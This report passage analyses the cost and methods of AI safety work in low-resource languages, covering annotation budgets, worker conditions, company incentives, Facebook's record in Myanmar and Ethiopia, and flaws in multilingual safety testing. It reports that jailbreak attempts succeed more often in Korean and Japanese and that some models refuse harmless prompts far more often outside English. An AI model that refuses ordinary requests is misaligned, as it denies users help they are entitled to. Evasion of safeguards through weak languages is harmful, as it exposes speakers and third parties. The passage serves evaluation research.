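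These ratios hardly affect the labelling budget. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support chatbot on GPT-4o, handling 100,000 chats a month, would cost about $600 in English and $3,000 in Odia at their exchange rate. Even in Odia, that is 3 cents per chat, far less than it usually costs to have a person judge one answer. The extra tokens matter more to companies that serve Odia speakers every day, and to users, who get slower answers and reach the model's length limit sooner in a long conversation.

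### Working conditions

Workers bear part of the cost themselves through unpaid training, which is partly why the developer's fixed cost looks lower. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, raters at Outlier said the company mostly did not pay for training and meetings. Counting those hours, a rater in Portugal estimated the real rate at about $4 an hour, one in the United States at less than $5 and one in Germany at $7. A few raters can't represent a platform of several hundred thousand workers, but the US rater's estimate is a fifth of the average rate Outlier advertises for English.

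SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, reports that some online platforms pay for a task only if the client approves the result. The worker therefore absorbs the loss when an item is rejected. The formula instead divides by y on the assumption that the developer pays for items it later rejects. SOMO also reports that workers at Covalen in Dublin, which provides Meta with services including AI training, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better wages and leave.

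These accounts concern AI training work in general. Safety labellers also face the strain of reading harmful material for hours. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing firm Sama $12.50 an hour for work that included labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The Kenyan labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and those the magazine interviewed said the work had harmed them mentally. The contract rate was at least six times the labellers' take-home pay, so local wages are a poor guide to what a developer spends.

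Some recent projects have tried to treat annotators better. Annotators for *SEA-Guard* could decline sensitive material, and Azime and colleagues had a model write the harmful prompts, partly to reduce people's exposure to them. They also gave every annotator a contract and paid by international wage standards, though they did not publish the amounts. Such protections cost money and leave fewer people to rate each item, particularly in a language with only two or three raters.

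### How many labels a language needs

In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort news by topic in 16 languages and to recognise the sentiment of tweets in 12. Nearly all the languages are spoken in Africa. The classifier uses only short sequences of letters, and they gave it anywhere from 25 to several thousand labelled examples to train on. They scored it from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

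With 100 labels, the news classifier reached 72% of the score it achieved with all the available data, and with 400 it reached 90%. Sentiment was harder. The classifier reached 78% with 400 labels, and in 11 of the 12 languages it was still improving when the data ran out. To estimate how many labels would be enough, the researchers fitted a curve to each language:

s = a − b × L^(−d),

where s is the score with L labels, a is the ceiling, and b and d determine how quickly the score approaches it. For the median language, the curve reached 95% of the full-data score at 575 labels for news and about 2,300 for sentiment. In Hausa, 400 news labels gave a score of 0.84, against 0.88 with all 2,219. For sentiment, 400 labels gave 0.62, and it took the full 14,172 to reach 0.76.

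Labels from other languages helped mostly when there were few labels in the target language. Adding them to 25 target-language labels raised the news score by 0.20 on average, but adding them to 800 brought no gain. *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models* (Moniz, Patra and Gormley, 2022), an earlier study of European languages and Japanese, also found that a fixed number of labels produced better results in one shared model than in separate ones.

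Recognising a threat is probably more like judging sentiment than sorting news, since threats and sentiment both depend on tone, slang and context. But the numbers don't transfer to safety training, because the classifier had no pretraining, while a chatbot has already learned much of the language. Vangala and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large pretrained model reached about 93% of full performance on news with only ten examples per topic, so safety training might need fewer labels than the classifier did.

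Other differences suggest that safety training needs more labels. A safety dataset has to cover many policy areas and teach a model what to write as well as what to recognise. Mistakes are also more serious than in sorting news articles, because one bad answer may be enough to help someone commit a crime. The labelled examples must also resemble what people will write. In the Amharic tweets, 52% of the training examples were neutral but 67% of the test examples were negative, and a classifier with 100 labels scored only 0.09. Translated English prompts could create a similar mismatch with what Hausa speakers ask.

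Existing datasets are fairly small. AfriGuard has 948 to 980 training prompts per language. The multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 8,063 samples in 13 languages, an average of about 620 per language.

### Five thousand labels in English and in Hausa

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 verdicts on whether an answer is safe, in English from raters in the United States and in Hausa from raters in Nigeria. This example assumes each verdict takes about 2.5 minutes, the time needed to check a single exchange in *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors.

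| | English | Hausa | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $25 | $9 | Outlier average for English; Hausa assumed |
| Minutes per judgement | 2.5 | 2.5 | *SafeTutors* |
| Judgements per label | 2 | 3 | Assumed |
| Checking the translation | None | $0.40 | *InstructLR*, for a different kind of text |
| Tokens for one answer | $0.01 | $0.02 | GPT-5 price and Câmara's ratio; 1,000 English tokens assumed |
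| Share of items that survive | 95% | 85% | Assumed |
| **Unit cost** | **$2.20** | **$1.82** | Calculated |
| Fixed cost | $5,000 | $30,000 | Assumed |
| **Total for 5,000 labels** | **about $16,000** | **about $39,000** | Calculated |
| **Cost per label** | **$3.20** | **$7.82** | Calculated |

A Hausa label costs more than twice as much as an English one, even though Hausa raters earn little more than a third of the American rate. Extra opinions, translation and rejected items cancel most of the saving on wages, and the fixed cost cancels the remainder and pushes the total above the English figure. The English figure is low because the developer is assumed to have a policy and a pool of trained raters already.

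The $30,000 cost of starting work in Hausa is a guess, but Hausa would be the cheaper language only if the true figure were below about $6,900. A coordinator working full time for 12 weeks at an assumed $15 an hour would cost $7,200, not counting the cost of adapting the policy and training raters.

Once the team exists, further labels cost less in Hausa than in English. Another 5,000 would cost about $9,100 in Hausa and $11,000 in English. Over the whole project, though, Hausa would remain more expensive until each language had about 65,000 labels, far more than the datasets above contain. A developer that buys a small batch in Hausa and then disbands the team pays the fixed cost again for the next batch.

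Red-teaming has similar fixed costs, but here the developer is buying failures it can fix. If a tester earns p dollars an hour, spends m minutes on each attempt and succeeds in a share f of attempts, one failure costs

p × m / (60 × f).

Annotators for *SafeTutors* took about six minutes to check each conversation, and a red-teamer might need about as long to hold one. If we assume that 2% of English attempts and 7% of Hausa attempts succeed, finding one failure costs $125 in English and about $13 in Hausa, at the same pay rates as before. The first failures in a neglected language are therefore cheap to find once testers are in place, but later ones cost more to find as training removes the obvious ones.

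Automation can lower the cost per attempt. When Trajectory Labs tested Claude Fable 5.1's protections against cyberattacks, it sent a request every 41 seconds on average, so software probably sent many of the requests. Software can write attempts in Hausa too, but the developer still needs someone who reads Hausa to confirm that an answer is dangerous.

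## What a language is worth to a company

The example's Hausa project, at $39,000 for 5,000 labels, would be a tiny expense for a large developer. OpenAI ended November 2026 with $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At that rate, it takes in enough money every 40 minutes or so to fund the same project in 100 languages. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to explain why developers leave languages out, and they may just expect little in return.

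A company that cared only about profit would compare the cost with

V = g × n × a + B + h × (X + D) + E.

Here V is the value of the safety work to the company, n is the number of people who use the model in the language, and a is the yearly profit from each of them. Without the work, the company would lose a share g of that profit because users would leave or a government would block the product. B is the profit from business contracts that require testing in the language. The work also lowers the probability of a scandal by h, and a scandal would cost the company X in fines and lawsuits and D in lost reputation. E is the expected profit from markets that the company could not enter without the work. No developer has published such a calculation, but public data allow rough estimates of several terms.

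### Users and revenue

Developers publish usage figures by country but rarely by language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes an Anthropic study that covered the 20 most-used languages on Claude.ai, so Anthropic evidently has counts by language. But the study sampled these languages evenly, so it doesn't show how much people use each one.

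India probably has the widest gap between use and revenue. Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director there, said in November 2026 that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). He gave no total, but OpenAI had put the figure above 100 million in February, so it may now be around 200 million.

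Few of these people pay much. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs 399 rupees a month in India, or less than $5. OpenAI gave it away for a year to Indians who signed up from November 4, 2025, and the first of them now have to cancel or start paying, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). If 5% of 200 million users paid that price, the subscriptions would bring in less than $600 million a year, a little over 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

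App-store data show the same pattern. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that India accounted for 16% of the year's generative AI app downloads but less than 1% of spending in those apps. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* cites another Sensor Tower report that puts India's share of downloads at about one in five. Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs* reports that the United States has a smaller share of ChatGPT's installs than India but accounts for over 38% of the app's revenue.

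Anthropic's figures are less lopsided, partly because fewer Indians use its model. The company divides each country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a result of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 4.6 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. India ranked second in total use that November but 101st of 116 countries per person. Income explains most of the variation between countries, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report, and the gap is not closing. Anthropic found that by March the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of total per-person use, up from 45%.

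About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a report on the company's IPO filing by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026).

| Measure | India | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai use, November 2025 | 5.8% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude.ai use, earlier in 2025 | – | 21.6% | Anthropic |
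| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | – | about 67% | 东方财富网 |
| ChatGPT app installs since launch | 13.7% | 10.3% | Mathrubhumi |
| ChatGPT app revenue since launch | – | over 38% | Mathrubhumi |
| Generative AI app downloads, 2025 | 16% | – | Rediff |
| Spending in generative AI apps, 2025 | under 1% | – | Rediff |

An American install of ChatGPT brings in 3.7 times the worldwide average, while an Indian download of an AI app brings in less than a sixteenth of the average. If the two sets of figures are comparable, an American user is worth at least 59 times as much as an Indian one. But most of OpenAI's revenue comes from outside the app stores, including subscriptions bought on the web and sales to businesses. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* estimates that ChatGPT's app took in $301 million in April 2026, a rate of $3.6 billion a year.

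Advertising may narrow the gap a little. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show ads in India to adults on the free and Go plans, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Free users' visits would then bring in some money. But advertisers pay much less to reach people with low incomes. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook earned $53.56 per user in the United States and Canada and $4.05 per user in Asia and the Pacific.

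None of these figures measures the value of Hindi or Tamil, because many Indians, and probably most of those who pay, write to chatbots in English. A company that used Indian revenue to value Tamil would overestimate it.

### Contracts, lawsuits and new markets

Anthropic gets far more of its revenue from large customers than from individual users. In the year to September 2026, just over 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 and together brought in 74% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. These customers paid an average of about $2.2 million each, while the roughly 40 million smaller customers who brought in the rest paid about $230 each.

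One contract can therefore pay for safety work in a language. If an Indian bank refuses to sign until Anthropic has tested its model in Tamil, a $100,000 contract would bring in more revenue than a project the size of the Hausa one would cost. A bank has good reason to insist, because its regulator holds it responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Individual users can't bargain like this, and most would have no way of knowing what to ask for.

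A contract in a country does not always create demand for safety in its languages. *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences to Indian universities and medical schools. The recipients include the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, which both teach in English. Companies that buy AI to write software have even less reason to ask about safety in Tamil.

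Lawsuits also favour people in rich countries. Courts often base compensation partly on lost earnings, so the death of a Californian costs a company more than the death of a farmer in Niger. The farmer's family would have to find a lawyer willing to take on a foreign company and a court willing to hear the case. Fines depend on how much the company earns in a place and on whether the regulator there has the staff to investigate.

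Entry into new markets gives a company a better reason to invest before the revenue arrives, because if it waits until Hausa is profitable, a competitor may already have the users. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* that Singh said OpenAI's real focus in India was Hindi and the regional languages, because most of the country does not use English as its main language. The plans he described included voice features and a product for cheap Android phones. These would bring in people who are less likely to read English and more likely to need the model to be safe in their own language.

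Safety work can also lose a company money. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7–2.3 billion, and the company loses some of it whenever it enforces its rules. If stricter training makes a model decline harmless requests in Hindi, paying users may leave for a competitor.

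### Where private and social value part

Suppose a million people use a model in Hausa and each brings in $1 of profit a year. If safety training stops 1% of them from leaving, the company keeps $10,000 a year, less than the $39,000 the labels cost. Each user would have to bring in $3.90 for the project to pay for itself in a year.

Suppose that each person asks one risky question a year and that the training lowers the rate of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%, which prevents 40,000 unsafe answers. Most would have done no damage, but a few might have led to a death. If the average harm is only $10, the users are better off by $400,000. That is ten times what the project costs, but a company that looked only at its own users' payments would still turn it down. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the project's value to users and its value to the company does not depend on them. The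 harm falls on the speakers and affects the company only if they leave, sue or attract attention.

Misuse in any language, by contrast, can damage the company everywhere. If someone uses Hausa to get help with an attack on a hospital in Ohio, American newspapers, customers and regulators will care little that the request was in Hausa. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion in October 2026. A scandal that cost it 1% of a year's revenue would cost $800 million. If the Hausa project reduced the probability of such a scandal by one in 10,000, it would save the company $80,000 on average, about twice the project's cost. A profit-seeking company therefore has a reason to do safety training in a language even if it has no customers who use it.

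This reason is weaker than the calculation suggests. Making Hausa safe hardly lowers the probability of a scandal if a wrongdoer can switch to Wolof. The company gains only if it protects all the weak languages or finds a defence that works across them. It might, for example, translate every request into English and run an English safety classifier on the result. That could stop many fraudsters, but it would do little for the suicidal student in Kano, who needs a good answer rather than a blocked one.

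A company also can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance, according to Sacra. If an attack did a trillion dollars of damage, most of the loss would fall on other people, so even a company that was very worried about misuse would spend less on preventing it than society would want.

Anthropic is not legally bound to maximise profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects and against its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore spend money on Hausa without showing that the spending will be profitable. They aren't required to, because the law largely leaves the balance to them. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only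 stockholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance.

### Facebook's languages and countries

Social media companies faced a similar choice a decade earlier, and the results are much better documented. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave journalists and US authorities a large collection of internal documents. According to one of them, reported by TIME, 87% of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up only 10% of daily users. That is at least 60 times as much per daily user as in the rest of the world. Another document, a 2020 summary described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), gave a similar split of 84% and 16%.

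Revenue explains only part of this. Users in the United States and Canada brought in about half of Facebook's revenue in 2020, so Facebook would have spent far more on other countries if it had divided its budget by revenue. That year's American presidential election and the attention of Congress probably account for some of the difference.

Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook sorted countries by the protection they would get during elections. Brazil, India and the United States came first, with "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy had most of the same resources, and a third group of 22 countries had no war rooms. Everywhere else, Facebook would look at election material only if its moderators passed it on. The company probably considered more than revenue, since it ranked India and Iran near the top even though Indian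 users brought in little revenue and Iran blocks Facebook.

A high priority did not guarantee staff who could read the posts. TIME reported that Facebook lacked the resources and expertise to cover India's 22 officially recognised languages while anti-Muslim posts increased. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* found that in Afghanistan the company had translated only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto. According to KTVZ, a television station that carried CNN's story, an employee noted that even the Pashto term for "hate speech" seemed wrong and that the instructions in Dari were about as bad. Afghans who wanted to report threats might have had to do so in English.

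Independent investigators have looked most closely at Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The United Nations' fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and that for most users in the country Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, and regretted that Facebook had not provided figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. The site's automatic translation had also turned a call to kill Muslims into a remark about a rainbow.

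Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR, which concluded in November 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed. By then it had 99 reviewers for the languages of Myanmar, and it said its systems and staff had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. The figure excludes hate speech that nobody found, but the increase suggests that Facebook could have done much better earlier if it had hired more people. None of these inquiries could measure how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

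The evidence on Ethiopia is thinner. War broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020. Facebook had not deployed classifiers to detect harmful posts in local languages in at-risk countries such as Ethiopia, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021). Local fact-checkers complained of too few staff and tools, and one employee of a fact-checking group affiliated with Facebook had to leave the country after intimidation. The researcher Berhan Taye reported posts with a team of volunteers and said that Facebook failed to take many of them down. In November 2021 attackers killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after posts on Facebook named and threatened him. His son sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor moderated posts for the region. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was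 responsible.

Facebook disputed much of this. A spokesman told The New York Times that the 87% figure was incomplete because it left out the company's fact-checking partners, most of whom work outside the United States. The company said it had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it, according to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From 'The Facebook Papers'*, and that native speakers reviewed posts in over 70 languages. On Ethiopia, it said in November 2021 that it could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali, and that it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content there in six months. But the complaint was about how Facebook divided its effort, which these totals don't show, since a company that reviews posts in 70 languages could have thousands of reviewers for one language and two for another.

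Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies, concluded that Facebook's allocation had contributed to ethnic violence. Rest of World, a news site, reviewed more than 60 reports on the documents Haugen leaked and found that they confirmed chronic underinvestment outside the West. Both relied largely on those documents, so they add little independent evidence of how Facebook spent its money. The findings on Myanmar are stronger because they came three years before the leak.

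One reason neglected languages and violence often coincide, according to Haugen, is that "the most fragile places in the world are linguistically diverse places". A company that covers languages in order of revenue will tend to get to their languages last.

### What carries over to chatbots

AI developers have much the same incentives as Facebook, which hired Burmese speakers in large numbers only after a catastrophe had made Myanmar important to its reputation. A developer that waits for a scandal before testing in Hausa would be acting the same way.

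A moderator who removes an English post does nothing about posts in Burmese, whereas safety training for a chatbot changes one model that answers in every language. English training may therefore give some protection in a language on which the company spends nothing. But the model can still behave differently from one language to another. In the study reported by The Decoder, which covered 309,815 conversations, Claude expressed the most caution in English and the most deference in Arabic, even after Anthropic adjusted for topic and task. The study did not test safety, and Anthropic used a Claude model to label the answers, which may have introduced some of the differences. However, a model that defers more to users might also be easier to talk into a harmful answer.

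Hate speech on Facebook reached thousands of people at once, and anyone who spoke Burmese could see it, but conversations with a chatbot are private. If a model gives dangerous medical advice to 500 people in Hausa, each of them sees one answer, and nobody outside the company can tell that it has happened 500 times. Activists in Myanmar warned Facebook for years before the violence of 2017 and had posts to show as evidence. Chatbots may leave campaigners with much less evidence, so the company could expect less damage to its reputation even if the harm is as great. Researchers can at least question a chatbot themselves, which is easier than testing how Facebook moderates posts.

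Misuse of a chatbot can also harm people far from where the language is spoken. A call to violence in Burmese was dangerous mainly in Myanmar, so Meta could neglect Burmese with little risk to its American users. A chatbot developer can't be as confident that the risk is small, because instructions obtained in Burmese can be used against anyone.

### Regional models and investment in local languages

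Governments and local companies have begun to build their own models. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. The Indian government chose Sarvam, the company with the efficient Odia tokeniser, to build a national model and subsidised its computing power. In September 2025 Nigeria released N-ATLAS, an open model for Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian-accented English.

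These models put pressure on the large developers by giving users an alternative, which raises g in the formula. Users notice within minutes whether a model writes good Hausa and what it costs, but most will never find out whether it would handle a crisis well. Competition is therefore likely to improve fluency and price well before it improves safety. A government that buys AI for schools or clinics could change this by making a safety test in its own languages a condition of the contract.

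Regional developers avoid much of the fixed cost an American company would pay for safety work, because they already employ people who speak the languages and are familiar with the local laws and scams. But they have far less money, and many start from an open model made elsewhere. Several versions of SEA-LION build on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so their safety depends partly on training that other companies did mostly in other languages.

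The large developers have also invested in these languages, mainly to make their models more capable in them. In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, written with 261 experts. OpenAI's agreement with a data-centre business owned by the Indian company TCS starts at 100 megawatts and could grow to a gigawatt, according to 杨. Google has paid for large collections of recorded speech in Indian and African languages, which help models understand what people say. When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, it announced that it had been gathering better training data in ten Indian languages. Some of that data may concern safety, but the company presented the work as a way to make Claude more fluent and useful.

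The World Bank likewise recommends more text data in underrepresented languages and support for local AI development. Such investment will make models more useful in those languages and bring in more users, which increases the harm a model can do there if its safety training doesn't also improve. The experts OpenAI hired to write questions about Indian food and history could also have written harmful requests in Tamil and judged the answers. Finding and vetting such experts is a large part of the fixed cost, so a developer that has already hired them to work on a model's ability could add safety work for little more than the cost of each label.

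## How safety is tested in different languages and what the tests find

Testers usually begin a multilingual safety test with a set of harmful prompts in English. They translate the prompts, collect a model's answers in each language, grade the answers and compare the results with those for English. A mistake at any step can make a model look safer or less safe in a language than it is.

Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested the safety of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in an exercise led by Singapore (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using 699 prompts from existing datasets. Most prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property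 and crime, and 251 tested whether a user could get the model to break its instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgments.

### Translating the prompts

A literal translation can lose the point of a prompt. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct much of it. The Farsi prompts used formal language, which differs greatly from the way people chat. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse.

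Researchers often use MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions and found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations. In the Bengali version, a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. A grader who sees only the Bengali will count a helpful answer as harmless, but one who sees the English original may count it as unsafe.

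The English prompts have faults too. When a model rated the 315 prompts for ambiguity, it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. The test counts a refusal to answer this question as safe, although it is over-refusal.

Testers can replace foreign names and settings in translated prompts with local ones, but the effect is hard to predict. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, compares translated prompts with culturally adapted ones. The open model Apertus-8B failed more often on the adapted prompts in all eight languages given as examples, while the other three models failed less often on them in most languages.

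### Collecting enough answers

A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and instructions on the next. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer once in ten runs, a single-run test will miss it nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and found that such borderline prompts were more common in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. The institutes used a single run per language, after checking that three runs in English and two in Japanese gave consistent results.

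The number of prompts also affects how much a test can show. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts. The same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yorùbá and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%). This is good evidence of an overall gap, but much weaker evidence about any one language. A model with a true failure rate of 4% would still give no unsafe answers to 75 prompts about one time in 20. Tagalog had five unsafe answers, and its difference from English falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

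The model in the earlier example had unsafe rates of 2% in English and 7% in Yorùbá. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester needs about 270 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Fifty prompts per language, the number assumed earlier for one policy area, would produce on average one failure in English and three or four in Yorùbá, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

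Testers can get more out of a small set by comparing answers to the same prompt in pairs. A prompt that fails in both languages, or in neither, is no help in telling them apart, so only the pairs with different results count. The Korean team found 127 such pairs among the attempts to make the models break their instructions. In 98 the attempt succeeded only in Korean, and in 29 only in English. If the two languages were equally safe, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √127, so the result is

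(98 − 29) / √127 ≈ 6.1

standard deviations from zero. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tests, although the calculation treats the pairs as independent, and some of the prompts closely resemble one another.

### Answers that are safe by accident

Models do not always reply in the language being tested. One of the two models in the joint exercise answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. Its Cantonese score therefore mostly measures how safely it writes in English and Mandarin.

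A model may also give a harmless answer because it did not understand the prompt rather than because of its safety training. One French prompt tested whether a model would follow an instruction not to discuss space travel. The model passed because it misread a question about the first Moon landing as one about the largest country in the world. The reply to a Telugu prompt about the parentage of someone in Yokohama switched between Telugu and English and ended with the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

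A model's poor understanding of a language can reverse the result of a safety test. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, and checked how well each model understood the prompts. Aya 101 gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yorùbá than in English, but it also understood very little Yorùbá. Compared with English, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B looked safer in Yorùbá, by 23 and 12 points respectively, and less safe in Pidgin, by 12 and 15 points. Pidgin is close enough to English for them to understand the request. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of prompts in English and 41% in Yorùbá. If a model is safe in Yorùbá only because it doesn't understand the language, it may well become less safe when its developer improves its Yorùbá.

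Testers can avoid mistaking every harmless answer for a refusal by recording more than "safe" or "unsafe". *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi included real refusals, comments on the language that avoided the request, and useless text. *A Translational Note* left out prompts asking for copyrighted material because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yorùbá.

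Safety tests need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model can refuse harmful prompts at similar rates across languages but refuse harmless ones more often in some. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One of them refused harmful prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others.

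### How often the judge is wrong

Few testers can pay people to read every answer, so most rely on a model judge. In the joint exercise, people disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of its verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, so the amount of text in a language doesn't determine how well a judge grades answers in it.

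The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked about DNA testing a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended a lawyer. The judge passed the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

The Japanese institute published a full breakdown for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

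| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Safe answers the judge called unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Unsafe rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

When a judge raises no false alarms, the rate it reports is

u′ = s × u,

where u is the true rate of unsafe answers and s is the share of them that the judge catches. In Japanese, s was about a half for the first model and a little over a third for the second. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in English and 50% in Japanese. A model with true rates of 5% in English and 9% in Japanese would then score 4.5% in both, and the tester would report no safety gap. A developer that uses a model judge therefore needs people to check a sample of answers in every language, including those the judge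 passed.

In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, possibly because a blunt "no" seems rude. The judge also graded the same story about a man defending his town differently when the man had an Afghan name.

Safety classifiers, which testers sometimes use as graders, can also miss more harmful answers in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested its classifier for model answers on the same conversations in 17 languages. The classifier missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

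Human verdicts are imperfect too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. In the Japanese part of the exercise, reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, so they may have agreed with it too readily. Zhang and colleagues report that two people agreed with the model judge, GPT-5.2, on 93% and 97% of 300 answers. But the sample included only 30 answers per language, and the reviewers relied on Google Translate for languages other than Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Their perfect agreement with the judge in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that it reads Swahili well. Zhang and colleagues also compared three model judges, which disagreed on 16% of answers in Javanese and 9.5% in English.

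### What the joint exercise found

After human correction, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Both models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15% of their English scores.

For some kinds of harm, the gaps between languages are larger than the averages suggest. The average gap between French and English was only about one percentage point, but both models did six to eight points better in French on prompts about private information and eight to ten points worse on attempts to make them break their instructions. In Japanese, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 points lower.

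Scores could depend more on the model than on the language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 points in one category.

Some of the worst answers differed only slightly from good ones. When asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised in English to keep away and call the authorities. In Farsi it gave much the same advice but also suggested talking to the neighbour, and the judge accepted both answers.

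The institutes describe their results as indicative. They finished testing in February 2025, on two models that are now old, and had very few reviewers for many languages. Their method and their record of what went wrong with it will probably stay useful longer than the results.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

If a model fails on a prompt in Swahili, the model may be unsafe in general, the prompt may be difficult in any language, or something may go wrong in Swahili in particular. An ordinary failure rate mixes these together. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. They treated each model as a pupil and each prompt as a question. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

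P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

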